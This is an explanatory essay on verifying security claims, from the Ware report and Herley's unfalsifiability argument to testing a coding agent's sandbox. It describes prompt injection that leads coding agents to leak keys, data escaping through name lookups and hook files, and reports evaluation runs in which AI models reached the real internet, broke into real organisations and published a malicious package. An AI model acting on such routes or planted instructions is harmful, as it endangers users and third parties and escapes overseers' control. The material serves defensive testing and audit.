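# Verifying security: self-audit, red-teaming, outside audit and proof, with their use on AI agent systems

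## What a security claim says and how it can be checked

Security verification means producing evidence for or against the claim that a system withstands attack. The system may be an operating system, a bank's payment network or an AI program that runs commands on a developer's laptop. To gather this evidence, organisations inspect their own safeguards, pay people to attack them, bring in outside auditors, keep records that strangers can check and, in a few cases, prove mathematically that the software has a given property. The evidence can give assurance, the engineering term for justified confidence in a security claim. How much assurance a test or an audit gives depends on the claim being checked, and many security claims are too vague to check.

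### The parts of a security claim

A checkable security claim includes the system, the property it maintains, the attacker it maintains that property against, and the conditions and period in which the claim holds. "The system is secure" can't be checked because it identifies the system only loosely and leaves out everything else.

In a security claim, the description of the attacker needs the most care. A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do, and a safeguard that suffices under one threat model may be useless under another. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written by a specialist panel for the US Air Force, found this problem in the commercial operating systems of the time. Their designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident, so the protections gave some defence against a faulty program but almost none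 against a malicious user.

A security claim can also be true under some conditions and false under others. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), usually called the Ware report after the task force's chairman, concluded that the technology of the day could give acceptable security in a closed environment, where cleared users sat at guarded consoles on protected lines, but not in an open one, where some users had no clearance and the consoles and lines were unprotected.

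People most often forget the period that a security claim covers. A check of one release does not carry over to the next. Anderson's second volume pointed out that so much of a large operating system ran with high privileges that the vendor's next update might well introduce a new security problem.

Vague security claims persist partly because supporting evidence is easy to find. Every uneventful month is consistent with "our network is safe", whereas a single packet delivered to an outside address would refute the more precise claim "nothing on this machine can contact the outside". In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot draw on the philosophy of science to explain that the less precise a claim is, the more observations are consistent with it and the fewer could refute it. They argue that stating what evidence would falsify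 a claim exposes its hidden assumptions.

### A coding agent and its package mirror

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, with limited supervision between steps. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A purchasing agent is high on their scale if it reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without anyone approving the steps in between. A classifier that scores an application for a person to decide on is low. A coding agent belongs towards the high end. It reads a code repository, writes changes, runs the program to test them, and installs the software libraries the program needs.

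Suppose a company gives its developers such an agent and tells them that the agent's sandbox has no route to the internet except through an approved package mirror. A sandbox is an environment meant to confine what a program can read, change or contact. A package mirror is a server that holds copies of software libraries. This one holds only libraries the company has approved, so the agent can install them without visiting public sites.

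The company has good reason to want this. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of NVIDIA's AI red team, names prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents. The attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a proposed code change or a settings file in a repository, and the agent carries them out with the developer's permissions. If the agent has open network access, it could send out the access keys that are often stored in a developer's workspace, or open a remote shell, which lets the attacker run commands on the machine. Blocking network access prevents both, unless the attacker can exploit another flaw.

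As the company worded it, the claim covers only some of what a checker would need.

| Part | As first worded | A version that somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| System | "The sandbox" | A named release of the agent, its sandbox and its network proxy, with a stated configuration, on a developer's laptop |
| Property | "No route to the internet" except the mirror | No process in the sandbox can exchange data with any outside host except the mirror, by name lookups or any other means |
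| Attacker | Missing | Can plant text in anything the agent reads, and so can get any code to run inside the sandbox; has no other access to the laptop |
| Conditions | Missing | The developer has approved no exceptions; the laptop's operating system and the mirror are themselves sound |
| Period | Missing | From installation until the next change of release or configuration |

An agent can leak data through name lookups. Before a program contacts a site, it asks a resolver, a kind of directory server, for the site's numeric address. An attacker who owns a domain can have the agent look up an invented name under that domain, with stolen data spelled out in the name. The resolver forwards the query to the attacker's server, so the data leaves the laptop without any connection that a web proxy would see. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated trusted resolvers, but this helps only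 to the extent that those resolvers refuse to forward such queries. The wording of the company's claim leaves open whether a lookup counts as a route to the internet. The agent's requests may also reach the outside through the approved mirror, if the mirror fetches missing packages from a public site on request.

### The infrastructure around the model

Agent infrastructure is everything around the model that lets it act. The threat model assumes that an attacker may be steering the model, so the claim about the mirror relies only on the other parts of the system.

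The program that runs the model passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results, and the company relies on this program to ask for the developer's approval where the rules require it. Tools, and the connectors that link the agent to other services, should do what a request specifies and no more. Credentials are the passwords and keys to those services. Each should give as little access as possible, and NVIDIA recommends supplying them without ever sharing them with the agent. The sandbox confines the agent's processes to certain files and system functions. A firewall or a proxy (a relay that traffic must pass through) enforces rules about which hosts those processes may contact. Logs should hold a complete and unaltered record of what happened, and monitors, which may be people or software, should detect trouble in time for somebody to act.

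The mirror claim depends mostly on the sandbox and the network rules, and on where they are enforced. The program that runs the model can inspect a command before it starts. But NVIDIA warns that once the command launches another process, the program can neither see nor control that process, and attackers exploit this by calling a forbidden tool through a permitted one. Controls in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

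Many coding agents support hooks, which are commands that run automatically on some event. Hooks and the start-up scripts of connectors often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit the file where a hook is defined can get its own code to run there too. Data could then leave the laptop even if the sandbox worked perfectly. This is why NVIDIA wants agents blocked from changing configuration files, wherever they are, even with the user's approval. It is also a reason to define "the system" broadly enough to include hooks and start-up scripts.

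Each of these measures is a control, meaning anything intended to prevent, detect or limit harm, from a firewall rule to an access check. A control's design is sound if the control would do its job when working as written. Its operating effectiveness is whether it actually did that job over a given period. For example, a proxy rule that permits only the mirror is well designed. If a developer approves one connection to an outside site in March and the software remembers the approval for every later run, the rule's design is still sound, but the rule has not worked since March. NVIDIA says this sort of exception should require a new approval each time, though it concedes that developers who face constant requests start to approve them without reading them.

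### Evidence for the claim

A customer asks the company to back up its claim about the mirror. The easiest thing to send is a policy document stating that agents may contact only the mirror, which is evidence of what management intends. A copy of the proxy's configuration file is better because it shows how the control is designed, with only one entry in the list of permitted hosts. Someone still has to show that the proxy loaded this file, that no other rule overrides it, and that the agent's traffic goes through the proxy.

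A connection attempt tests the running machine. If an engineer opens a command line inside the sandbox, tries to fetch a page from an outside site and is refused, the control worked for that destination and protocol at that moment. A hired attacker's failure is evidence about many more routes, since a skilled person will also try the name lookups, the hooks, the mirror's own functions and combinations that the designers never considered. The strength of that evidence depends on the attacker's skill and time and on which targets the contract permits. Anderson held that even an unsuccessful break-in attempt gives no grounds for certifying a system, because there may be a route that nobody has found yet.

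An outside auditor's opinion addresses different concerns for the customer: whether the person vouching for the control has a reason to overstate how well it works, and whether the control worked all year or only on the day of the test. However, the auditor may have to rely on records that the company produced.

Formal verification means a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover every case at once. For example, it could show that the firewall rules, as modelled, let packets through only to the mirror's address. Mathematics alone cannot establish whether the laptop behaves like the model, because that is a question of fact. Herley and van Oorschot stress this limit for mathematical models in general.

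So the order from weak to strong is only rough. A proof about the firewall rules doesn't help if an administrator switched the firewall off last week, but a ten-second connection attempt might reveal the problem. An auditor's opinion based on the policy document and a few screenshots may be weaker evidence than a week of attacks by a competent red team.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also distinguish who could have altered a record from what the record covers. In their example, a measuring tool cuts off a web response at a size limit and then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the data, from what remains. The digest is correct, and anyone can sign it and protect it from tampering, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page. A tamper-proof log from the company's proxy is similarly limited, because a process that bypasses the proxy leaves no entry in the log.

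### From the Ware report to the Common Criteria

Much of this thinking goes back to the US military's first attempts to share computers among users with different clearances. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1979), the declassified reissue of the 1970 report, describes the older principle of isolating the whole machine in a place that outsiders could hardly enter. User terminals scattered over a wide area made that impossible. The Defense Science Board's task force concluded that software safeguards alone would not be enough and asked for a technical agency to certify systems.

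Two years later Anderson's panel criticized finding holes and patching them one by one. For systems that mix classification levels, it called this "futile" without a better technical foundation. The panel knew of one large system that had just been repaired this way, with more than 250 changes and 10 to 15 person-years of work. A second attack on it succeeded with less than one person-week of effort. The panel estimated that $500,000 of repairs raised the cost of a break-in from $3,000 to $8,000. Those estimates are rough and come from people who wanted funding for a different approach, but the repaired system was real. The panel believed that developers had no precise model of secure operation, so nobody could tell when the patching was finished.

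It proposed to build systems around a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The company's proxy would meet this standard if the agent could not change its rules, no traffic could bypass it, and someone could examine all of it.

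The Department of Defense (1985) turned such ideas into a grading scheme, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book and first issued in 1983. Its four divisions run from D, minimal protection, to A, verified protection. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, counts seven classes within them, all aimed at standalone computers. The scheme separates the security features a product must have from the assurance that they are "present and functioning as intended", and it requires more evidence for higher grades. In division C and the lower part of B, assurance comes mostly from testing the security-relevant parts of the system, while the top class, A1, requires a verified design. The grade applied only to the product, so the responsible agency still had to certify and approve the system in a particular setting before anyone could process classified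 data on it there.

In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015), who sat on Anderson's panel, describes the scheme as part of a wider change in government strategy, from paying for research and new systems to evaluating commercial products. The international Common Criteria eventually replaced the Orange Book. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a "security target" that describes the product, the threats it should withstand and the assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory then evaluates the product against that document. After almost fifteen years, the Common Criteria moved to simpler requirements and a more deterministic evaluation process.

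## Why no observation shows that a system is secure

Anderson's panel would not accept a failed break-in as grounds for certifying a system, because another route in might remain. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, extends this caution to every kind of observation. Even if a system runs for decades without trouble and skilled attackers fail to break it, nobody has observed that it is secure. From this he concludes that no observation can refute the claim that a given safeguard is necessary.

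### Herley's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. A system is secure if bad outcomes will not happen to it. This is a statement about the future, with no end date.
2. People recognise a bad outcome when it happens. A single one shows that the system was insecure.
3. If nothing bad has happened yet, it still may. Waiting longer doesn't settle the matter, since the harm could always come later.
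4. So nobody can observe that a system belongs to the set of secure systems. Herley calls such a set untestable.
5. To refute the claim "every secure system has safeguard X", somebody would have to point to a secure system without X. By step 4 nobody can, so no possible observation refutes the claim.

Step 2 favors the defender, because some harm leaves no trace that the victim would notice. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, gives the example of Markup, an image editor that Google introduced with Android 9 in 2018. When a user cropped a picture, the tool left the removed part in the file, and security researchers discovered this only in 2023. Someone who cropped the number out of a credit card photo could have shared the photo for five years without any sign of trouble. A coding agent might likewise leak data through name lookups without anyone noticing.

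Passwords illustrate step 5. Suppose an expert says that a password of six lowercase letters is not secure. Herley used one at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the expert, because a thief could still guess it.

Mathematics alone cannot show that a system is secure either. If a secure password is defined as one with more than six characters, shorter passwords are insecure by definition, but it doesn't follow that people with longer passwords suffer fewer thefts. Herley and van Oorschot make this point about the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is true even when attackers steal keys instead of guessing them, although length then makes no difference. Any conclusion about thefts requires an assumption about attackers, for example that they can try every 64-bit key but not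 every 128-bit key.

Assumptions about what attackers can do are hard to check. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. The opposite mistake may never come to light. For instance, a designer may wrongly assume that attackers will get hold of the site's file of scrambled passwords, and the fact that no one has stolen it so far doesn't show that no one can.

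### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A safeguard is sufficient if every system that has it is secure, and necessary if every system without it is insecure. Herley's example is random passwords longer than 40 characters, which are presumably sufficient against guessing. An attacker who guessed one would refute the claim of sufficiency. The claim that such passwords are also necessary means that every other kind of password can be guessed, and it isn't refuted by a shorter password that has gone unguessed, however long that lasts.

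People easily confuse the two claims because the same evidence seems to support both. For example, every time an attacker guesses a short password, the result is consistent with both "long passwords are enough" and "only long passwords are enough".

Treating sufficient safeguards as necessary does the most damage when there are several of them, because each may be sufficient against one danger while all of them together may be impossible. For example, a separate password for each account is sufficient to prevent a breach at one site from exposing the user's accounts elsewhere. Herley cites a calculation by Florêncio and colleagues for a user with 100 accounts, each with its own 40-bit password, picked at random from 2^40 (about a trillion) possibilities. The user would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. The passwords account for 4,000 bits, and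 remembering which password goes with which account takes about 525 more, since there are 100! ways to pair them and log₂(100!) is about 525.

Hardly anyone can memorise a unique password for each of 100 accounts. If security required it, practically nobody with that many accounts would be secure, a conclusion Herley calls absurd. In practice people reuse passwords or write them down, and a list of supposedly necessary rules doesn't help them decide which rule to break first.

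### Why safeguards accumulate

Suppose the company with the coding agent reads about an attack elsewhere and starts requiring developers to approve every package installation by hand. Two years pass without an incident. A developer proposes dropping the rule, and the security team replies that the lack of incidents shows the rule works. If there had been an incident, the team would have asked for a stricter rule.

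A newly observed attack, or even an imagined one, can justify adding a safeguard, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley calls this an upward ratchet. Useless safeguards pile up unless organisations never adopt one by mistake. The waste is tolerable when a safeguard takes mostly one-time effort, as with the formal analysis of a cryptographic protocol, but it is worse when a rule takes up people's time every day.

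The ratchet also leaves organisations unable to rank their safeguards. If each safeguard rests on its own untestable assumption, organisations can only choose between them by judging which assumption sounds more plausible. Herley cites a survey by Ion and colleagues in which 231 security experts differed greatly over which advice to ordinary users mattered most. He also looked for organisations that supported their password rules with evidence of better outcomes, and found none. Some called their rules "tips" or "best practices", which in his view amounts to making no claim at all.

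One of Herley and van Oorschot's own examples makes me think the ratchet is a little less rigid than this suggests.

In the late 1970s Morris and Thompson recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, to stop users from choosing English words. Users were expected to pick nearly random strings instead. Nobody could easily check whether they did, because sites stored passwords only in scrambled form, as Morris and Thompson had also advised. Researchers eventually measured what users chose and found that the rule did not have the predicted effect. The rule's effect on users' choices was therefore always testable, even though the claim that it improves security may not be.

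### Older limits on testing and on algorithms

Two older results also limit what anyone can establish about a program. Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His reason was the number of cases. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years. Testers therefore try a sample, which may miss the input that triggers a bug. Böhme mentions Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions. Developers had tested it with automatically generated inputs for years, but only a careful manual audit found a one-line division by zero that could have let an attacker crash it.

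Dijkstra's limit doesn't apply when there are few enough cases to test them all. If a firewall rule depends only on the port number, a tester can try all 65,536 values and know that the rule is always correct. Herley's limit still applies, because an attacker may get in by a route that doesn't involve the rule.

The other result is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which states that every non-trivial yes-or-no question about what programs do is undecidable. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, and undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. For example, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever contact an outside host.

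Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever contact an outside host. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in a simulation without network access and then, if P finishes, contacts an outside host. The new program contacts the host if and only if P finishes, so checking it would determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

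In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman found the same obstacle in access control. They modelled a system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands can add and remove rights, or create and delete rows and columns, when certain rights are already present. The security question is whether some sequence of commands could put a right into a cell that lacked it. They proved this undecidable in general by showing that the commands can imitate any computer program so that the right enters such a cell exactly when the program finishes. They also found that the question is decidable if each command performs only one elementary operation. It is also decidable if commands cannot create rows or columns, because the table then has finitely many possible states.

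Undecidability rules out any single method that works for all programs. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular program never contacts an outside host, or find an input that makes it do so. They can also build a system, such as a firewall with a fixed list of rules, that is simple enough for an algorithm to check. For more complicated programs, they use tools that sometimes err, either by reporting flaws that don't exist or by missing real ones.

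A column in Communications of the ACM goes further, calling it "effectively non-computable" to secure a system by finding and patching holes, on the grounds that uncountable flaws remain after each repair. Undecidability doesn't imply that flaws always remain. A small program might have three flaws, and its developers might fix all three, though they would still lack a general procedure for confirming that none is left.

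Neither result depends on the future. Even an infallible program checker could not tell the company whether somebody will bribe its administrator next year.

### Claims that observation can refute

Herley's conclusion applies to general claims about security that have no time limit. Many narrower claims could be refuted if they were false, and they are often more useful to a customer.

One remedy is to limit the claim to a stated period. Suppose the company's claim about the mirror covers only the year after installation. One stray packet would still refute it, but a complete record of that year's traffic with no stray packets would show that it was true. It would not establish anything about later years. The claim's conditions must also be specific. Herley objects to phrases such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because after any failed attack, someone can say the attacker wasn't motivated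 enough.

One successful attack can also refute a claim of sufficiency. Böhme's example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Researchers proved that programs running on it could not obtain information that the security policy denied them. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in execution time. This refuted the broader claim of confidentiality and showed engineers which property they had overlooked.

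A claim that a safeguard improves security is harder to test. One can compare people who use the safeguard with people who don't, and if the users fare better, the claim stands. If there is no difference, Herley lists three excuses, each of which is sometimes valid. The safeguard may be a backup, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may currently prefer an easier route. Finally, the harm may be too rare to measure. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a comparison would have to follow millions of people for several years.

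He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. For the company's proxy, the condition could be a file in the repository containing an instruction to send a dummy access key to an outside server. An engineer can run the agent on that file many times each with the proxy rule on and off. If the key arrives equally often in both cases, the rule does nothing against that attack.

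Herley and van Oorschot argue that the demand for consistency and self-correction applies to security as it does to any other subject, and that biological and military systems must also withstand adversaries. They are replying to researchers who object that security can't be tested like other subjects because its adversaries adapt and its technology keeps changing. The objection has some force against old results, which may no longer hold for new software or new attackers, so there is reason to repeat the tests.

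### A trial of phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations try to prevent this with training, and the US health department recommends annual courses and monthly simulated attacks for medium and large healthcare organisations. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such training works at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre.

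Between January and October 2023 the centre sent eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing to 19,789 employees, whom it had randomly assigned to five groups of roughly 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error page that didn't mention phishing. In the other four groups, a click led to a training page. Two of these groups got general advice, and two got advice about the message they had just fallen for. In each pair, one group got a static page and the other got interactive questions.

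The centre used ten messages and varied their order within each group. The trial was also large enough for a negative result to be informative. The researchers calculated that about 2,700 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

Training had a small effect. After adjustment for the message, the month and earlier failures, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups than in the control group (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). In absolute terms, the average difference across the ten messages was 1.7 percentage points. The choice of message mattered far more, as five of the messages show.

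| Subject of the message | Clicked, control group | Clicked, range of the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| DocuSign document | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Without a control group, an organisation that sent the vacation message in January and the Outlook message in August might see clicks fall from 31% to below 2% and credit its training, even though untrained employees would have shown the same fall.

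An employee's clean record was also a poor predictor of whether they would fall for a later phishing message. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven messages fell for the eighth.

The evidence on the annual course is weaker because every employee had to take it, so Ho and colleagues could only compare people who had finished it recently with people who had finished it long ago. They found no significant difference. That would be surprising if the course helped and its effect faded within months, as earlier studies suggest, but the comparison could not detect a benefit that lasts.

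The training pages had little effect partly because few people read them. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. In the interactive groups, employees who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. But employees chose whether to finish, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who does. With static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, perhaps because only people who keep clicking get the chance to complete several sessions.

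The trial covered a single organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords or breaches. It also didn't measure whether training makes people report suspicious emails faster. Still, an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees by Lain and colleagues found no benefit from training pages and some evidence of harm. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that such training, as organisations usually deliver it, doesn't give substantial protection against phishing, though they don't rule out a slight benefit.

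Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures, such as hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, may be a better use of money than training. This is plausible, but the trial didn't compare the two.

On average, 83.7% of employees were up to date with the annual course when a simulated message arrived. An auditor could verify that figure and conclude that the control was operating, without learning anything about whether the course reduced clicks.

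### Hardening by counterexample

Böhme accepts that nobody can guarantee the security of a large software system, and proposes to improve defences by searching for evidence against them. Developers put a defence in place and look for an attack that succeeds despite it. When they find one, they repair the system, work out why the defence failed, improve it against the most general version of the attack, and repeat the process.

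Suppose the company tests its sandbox by trying to open web pages, and a hired attacker gets data out through name lookups. Simple patching would block the lookups. Böhme would also have the company ask why its own test missed them, and extend the test to every protocol the sandbox can use. This partly answers the objection of Anderson's panel, which condemned patching because each repair left the underlying weakness in place.

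He applies the same loop to mathematical proofs. When an attack succeeds against a system with a proof of security, researchers should find the assumption, property or rule of reasoning that didn't match reality, correct it, prove the result again and invite new attacks.

Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, argues that a system may look secure only because nobody has a reason to attack it, and that a system with many publicly known flaws may be more secure than one with none. He recommends treating security as a matter of degree, measured by what an attack costs, and reporting failed searches for counterexamples instead of claiming that a defence is effective. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, gives a rough estimate of that cost. If nobody claims the reward, he infers that a successful attack would cost at least the amount on offer.

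An unclaimed bounty is evidence of security only if capable people have looked for flaws and would rather claim the bounty than sell to other buyers. Böhme reports that brokers offered $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete set of exploits against a phone, so an unclaimed bounty of $50,000 would be weak evidence that a phone is secure. His evidence that repeated hardening works is mostly anecdotal. He describes how phone makers gradually made it harder for users to remove the makers' restrictions, until a flaw that had once been enough was only the start of a long effort.

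The loop doesn't stop Herley's ratchet either. Developers can learn what to add from successful attacks, but they need comparisons like the phishing trial to learn what they can safely remove. Böhme's starting point, that some attack will always get past any defence, is itself unfalsifiable, because if a long search finds nothing, one can always answer that the searchers should have looked harder. It may be a sensible working assumption, but no test supports it over the view that a particular small system has no flaws left.

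### Who should bear the burden of proof

Herley complains that unfalsifiable claims reverse the burden of proof. People presume that a safeguard works until somebody shows that it doesn't, and nobody can show that. It is fairer to expect evidence from whoever wants others to rely on a claim or pay for a safeguard. For the package mirror, that is the company. It chose the wording, profits if customers believe the claim, and can easily try to send data out of the sandbox, which the customer usually can't.

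The rule also applies to critics. No observation could disprove a consultant's claim that "somebody will get out of this sandbox eventually", so the company has no way to answer it. The consultant should demonstrate an escape, or at least name a route and the conditions under which it would work. A customer who insists that the sandbox is insecure without manual approval of every package should say which attacks the approvals would stop, so that somebody can test whether they do.

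Safeguards against rare, severe harm can be tested before the harm occurs, when waiting for outcome data could be dangerous. A ship's crew can lower the lifeboats in harbour, with people in them, and time how long it takes. This doesn't show how many passengers would survive a storm, but it does reveal a boat that sticks. Planting a harmful instruction in a test repository is the same kind of drill for an AI agent.

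Some safeguards can't be tested even with a drill, and Herley grants that an untested measure may still have value. Whether to keep one then depends on how plausible the assumed attack is and how much the safeguard costs. A company that keeps a safeguard on those grounds should tell its customers that it is relying on a judgement, because they may otherwise take the safeguard's presence as evidence that it works.

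## Auditing one's own systems

In a self-audit, an organisation systematically checks its own controls. The auditors work through a list of security claims and look for evidence that the control behind each claim works. The company with the coding agent has little excuse for not checking its sandbox, because it can try to send data out of it at any time.

A self-audit starts from the statement the company gave its customers and isn't finished until there is evidence for or against every part of it. Monitoring, scanning and red-teaming supply some of that evidence, but they don't start from that statement. Monitoring looks for signs of trouble in a running system, and it reveals little about a control that nobody has tried to get past. Scanning runs a tool over many machines to find known flaws, such as an outdated release of the proxy software. A red team imitates an adversary with a goal,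 such as getting a dummy access key out of the sandbox by any route that works.

### From a claim to a test

A self-audit begins with a list of the security claims made about the system. These appear in contracts, customer questionnaires and policy documents. For AI agents, they also appear in prompts. A developer who writes "you have no internet access" is making a security claim that other people may rely on.

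For each claim, the auditors then find the controls it depends on. The mirror claim depends on at least four: a network rule that stops connections to any other host, a resolver that does not forward outside lookups, write protection on the files that define hooks, and a mirror that never fetches unapproved packages. If any of these fails, the claim may be false, so each needs its own test.

Before running a test, the auditors write down which result would count as a failure. For example, the test fails if a request sent from the sandbox appears in the log of a server the company runs outside the sandbox.

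The test has to run where the agent runs, on developers' laptops and from inside the agent's processes. A freshly installed test machine would pass even if half the developers had approved an exception that is still saved in their software. The auditors record the date, software releases, configuration and raw result, including any failures, and repeat the test after every change. In a column for the trade publication SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security vendor Pillar Security, lists material changes to models, tools, integrations and permissions among the reasons to retest.

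*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* (Pillitteri, 2022) is the current edition of SP 800-53A, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. It sorts assessment work into three methods, which it calls examine, interview and test. Assessors examine things such as documents, settings and procedures by reviewing or observing them, and they interview the people involved. They test a mechanism or activity by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen.

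For the sandbox, an auditor would examine the proxy's configuration file and interview the engineer who runs the mirror. The engineer might mention something that no file on the laptop shows, for example that the mirror downloads missing packages from a public site. The auditor would then test whether an agent can exploit this.

Each method can cover more or fewer items, and at the basic level NIST asks for a representative sample. If 5% of the laptops in a large fleet have a forgotten exception, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and a sample of 60 will do so about 5% of the time. A script can run the connection test on every laptop overnight, so there is little reason to sample.

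Organisations often stop at examining documents because it takes little effort. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, a column by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a public scheme from March 2026 that rates 26 products for confining agents. The scheme scores each product from 0 to 4 on seven layers, including the network boundary and the handling of credentials. A 0 means the product enforces nothing, a 1 means the confined program can ignore the restriction, and a 4 means the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The project includes a probe that can check the scores against a real sandbox, but its contributors inferred nearly all of the published scores from documentation.

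### Removing the control to test the check

If the connection test reports "blocked", the proxy rule may have stopped the request, but the outside server may also have been down, the laptop may have been offline, or the script may report every error as a block. To distinguish these cases, the auditors run a negative test, in which they remove the control and confirm that the check then fails; if it still passes, it was not measuring the control.

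The table applies this to the sandbox. In each test, the company checks the result on an outside server it owns, since a message inside the sandbox could be misleading.

| Test from inside the sandbox | Result if the control works | Control to remove | Result if the check works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a page from the company's outside server | No request in the server's log | The network rule | The request appears |
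| Look up an invented name under a domain the company owns | No query at the domain's name server | The resolver's restriction | The query appears |
| Ask the mirror for an unapproved package that the company has placed on an outside server | The mirror refuses and contacts nobody | The mirror's list of approved packages | The mirror fetches the package |
| Add a harmless command to a hook file | The system refuses the change | Write protection on the file | The command runs and contacts the server |

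Engineers should test a check by removing the control it covers on a copy of the environment, with dummy data and no agent at work. They should then restore the control and rerun the ordinary test. Sometimes the check still passes after they remove a rule because a second control, such as the office firewall, blocks the same request. The office is still protected in that case, but the result doesn't show whether the rule works, and a developer who works from home may have no second control.

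Passing a check is evidence that a rule works only if the check is more likely to fail when the rule is broken. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its network rule works, and runs a check that always passes when the rule works but passes one time in five when it is broken. A pass raises the company's confidence to about 98%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the check passes whether or not the rule works, confidence stays at 90% however many times the company runs it.

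A negative test shows only that the check would notice the loss of one particular control.

### Equifax's expired certificate

In 2017 attackers spent about eleven weeks inside the systems of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, and took personal data on more than 145 million people. Equifax had a device that was supposed to decrypt its network traffic and inspect it for attacks. The digital certificate the device needed for this had expired, so it kept passing encrypted traffic along without inspecting it.

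Official accounts differ on how long the device was inactive. *Data Protection* (US Government Accountability Office, 2018) reported that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. *The Equifax Data Breach* (majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2018) reported that the device had been inactive for 19 months. In both accounts, inspection had stopped before the attackers arrived. When employees installed a new certificate on 29 July, they saw suspicious traffic almost immediately.

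A device that isn't inspecting traffic produces no alerts, just like a working device on a network with no threats, so someone watching only for alerts can't tell them apart. Equifax could have checked the device every day by sending a harmless file through it that should trigger an alert. The test would have failed the day after the certificate expired.

Equifax also missed the flaw that let the attackers in. It scanned its systems for the flaw in March, but the scan did not find it in the online portal where customers disputed their credit records. A negative test of the scanner would have been to install the flaw on a spare server set up like the portal and see whether the scanner reported it.

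### An open route in the test environments

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, learned that some of its tests had run with unintended internet access. The tests measured how well models can attack computers, using capture-the-flag exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, which builds test environments for several AI developers, had supplied the faulty ones.

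Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own evaluation runs. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI, a competitor, disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test. It found six runs, the earliest from April, in which models had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. In four of the runs, a model attacked a company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

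Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, so the models didn't have to bypass any barrier to reach the internet. One connection attempt from each machine before the exercise would have exposed the misconfiguration. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access paths among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner.

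Only six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, about one in 23,500, which is rare enough for an ordinary review to miss. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and a random sample of 1% would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the incidents usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, in logs full of legitimate attacks on simulated targets. All this made the break-ins hard to spot, but it doesn't explain why nobody found the open route, which a test could have detected whether or not a model ever used it.

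Irregular partly blames the fictional company's name. Irregular's engineers check such names against existing companies and websites, but this time they missed a little-known domain. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain at any time. This would help in cases of mistaken identity, but it would not have helped with the published package, which involved no matching name.

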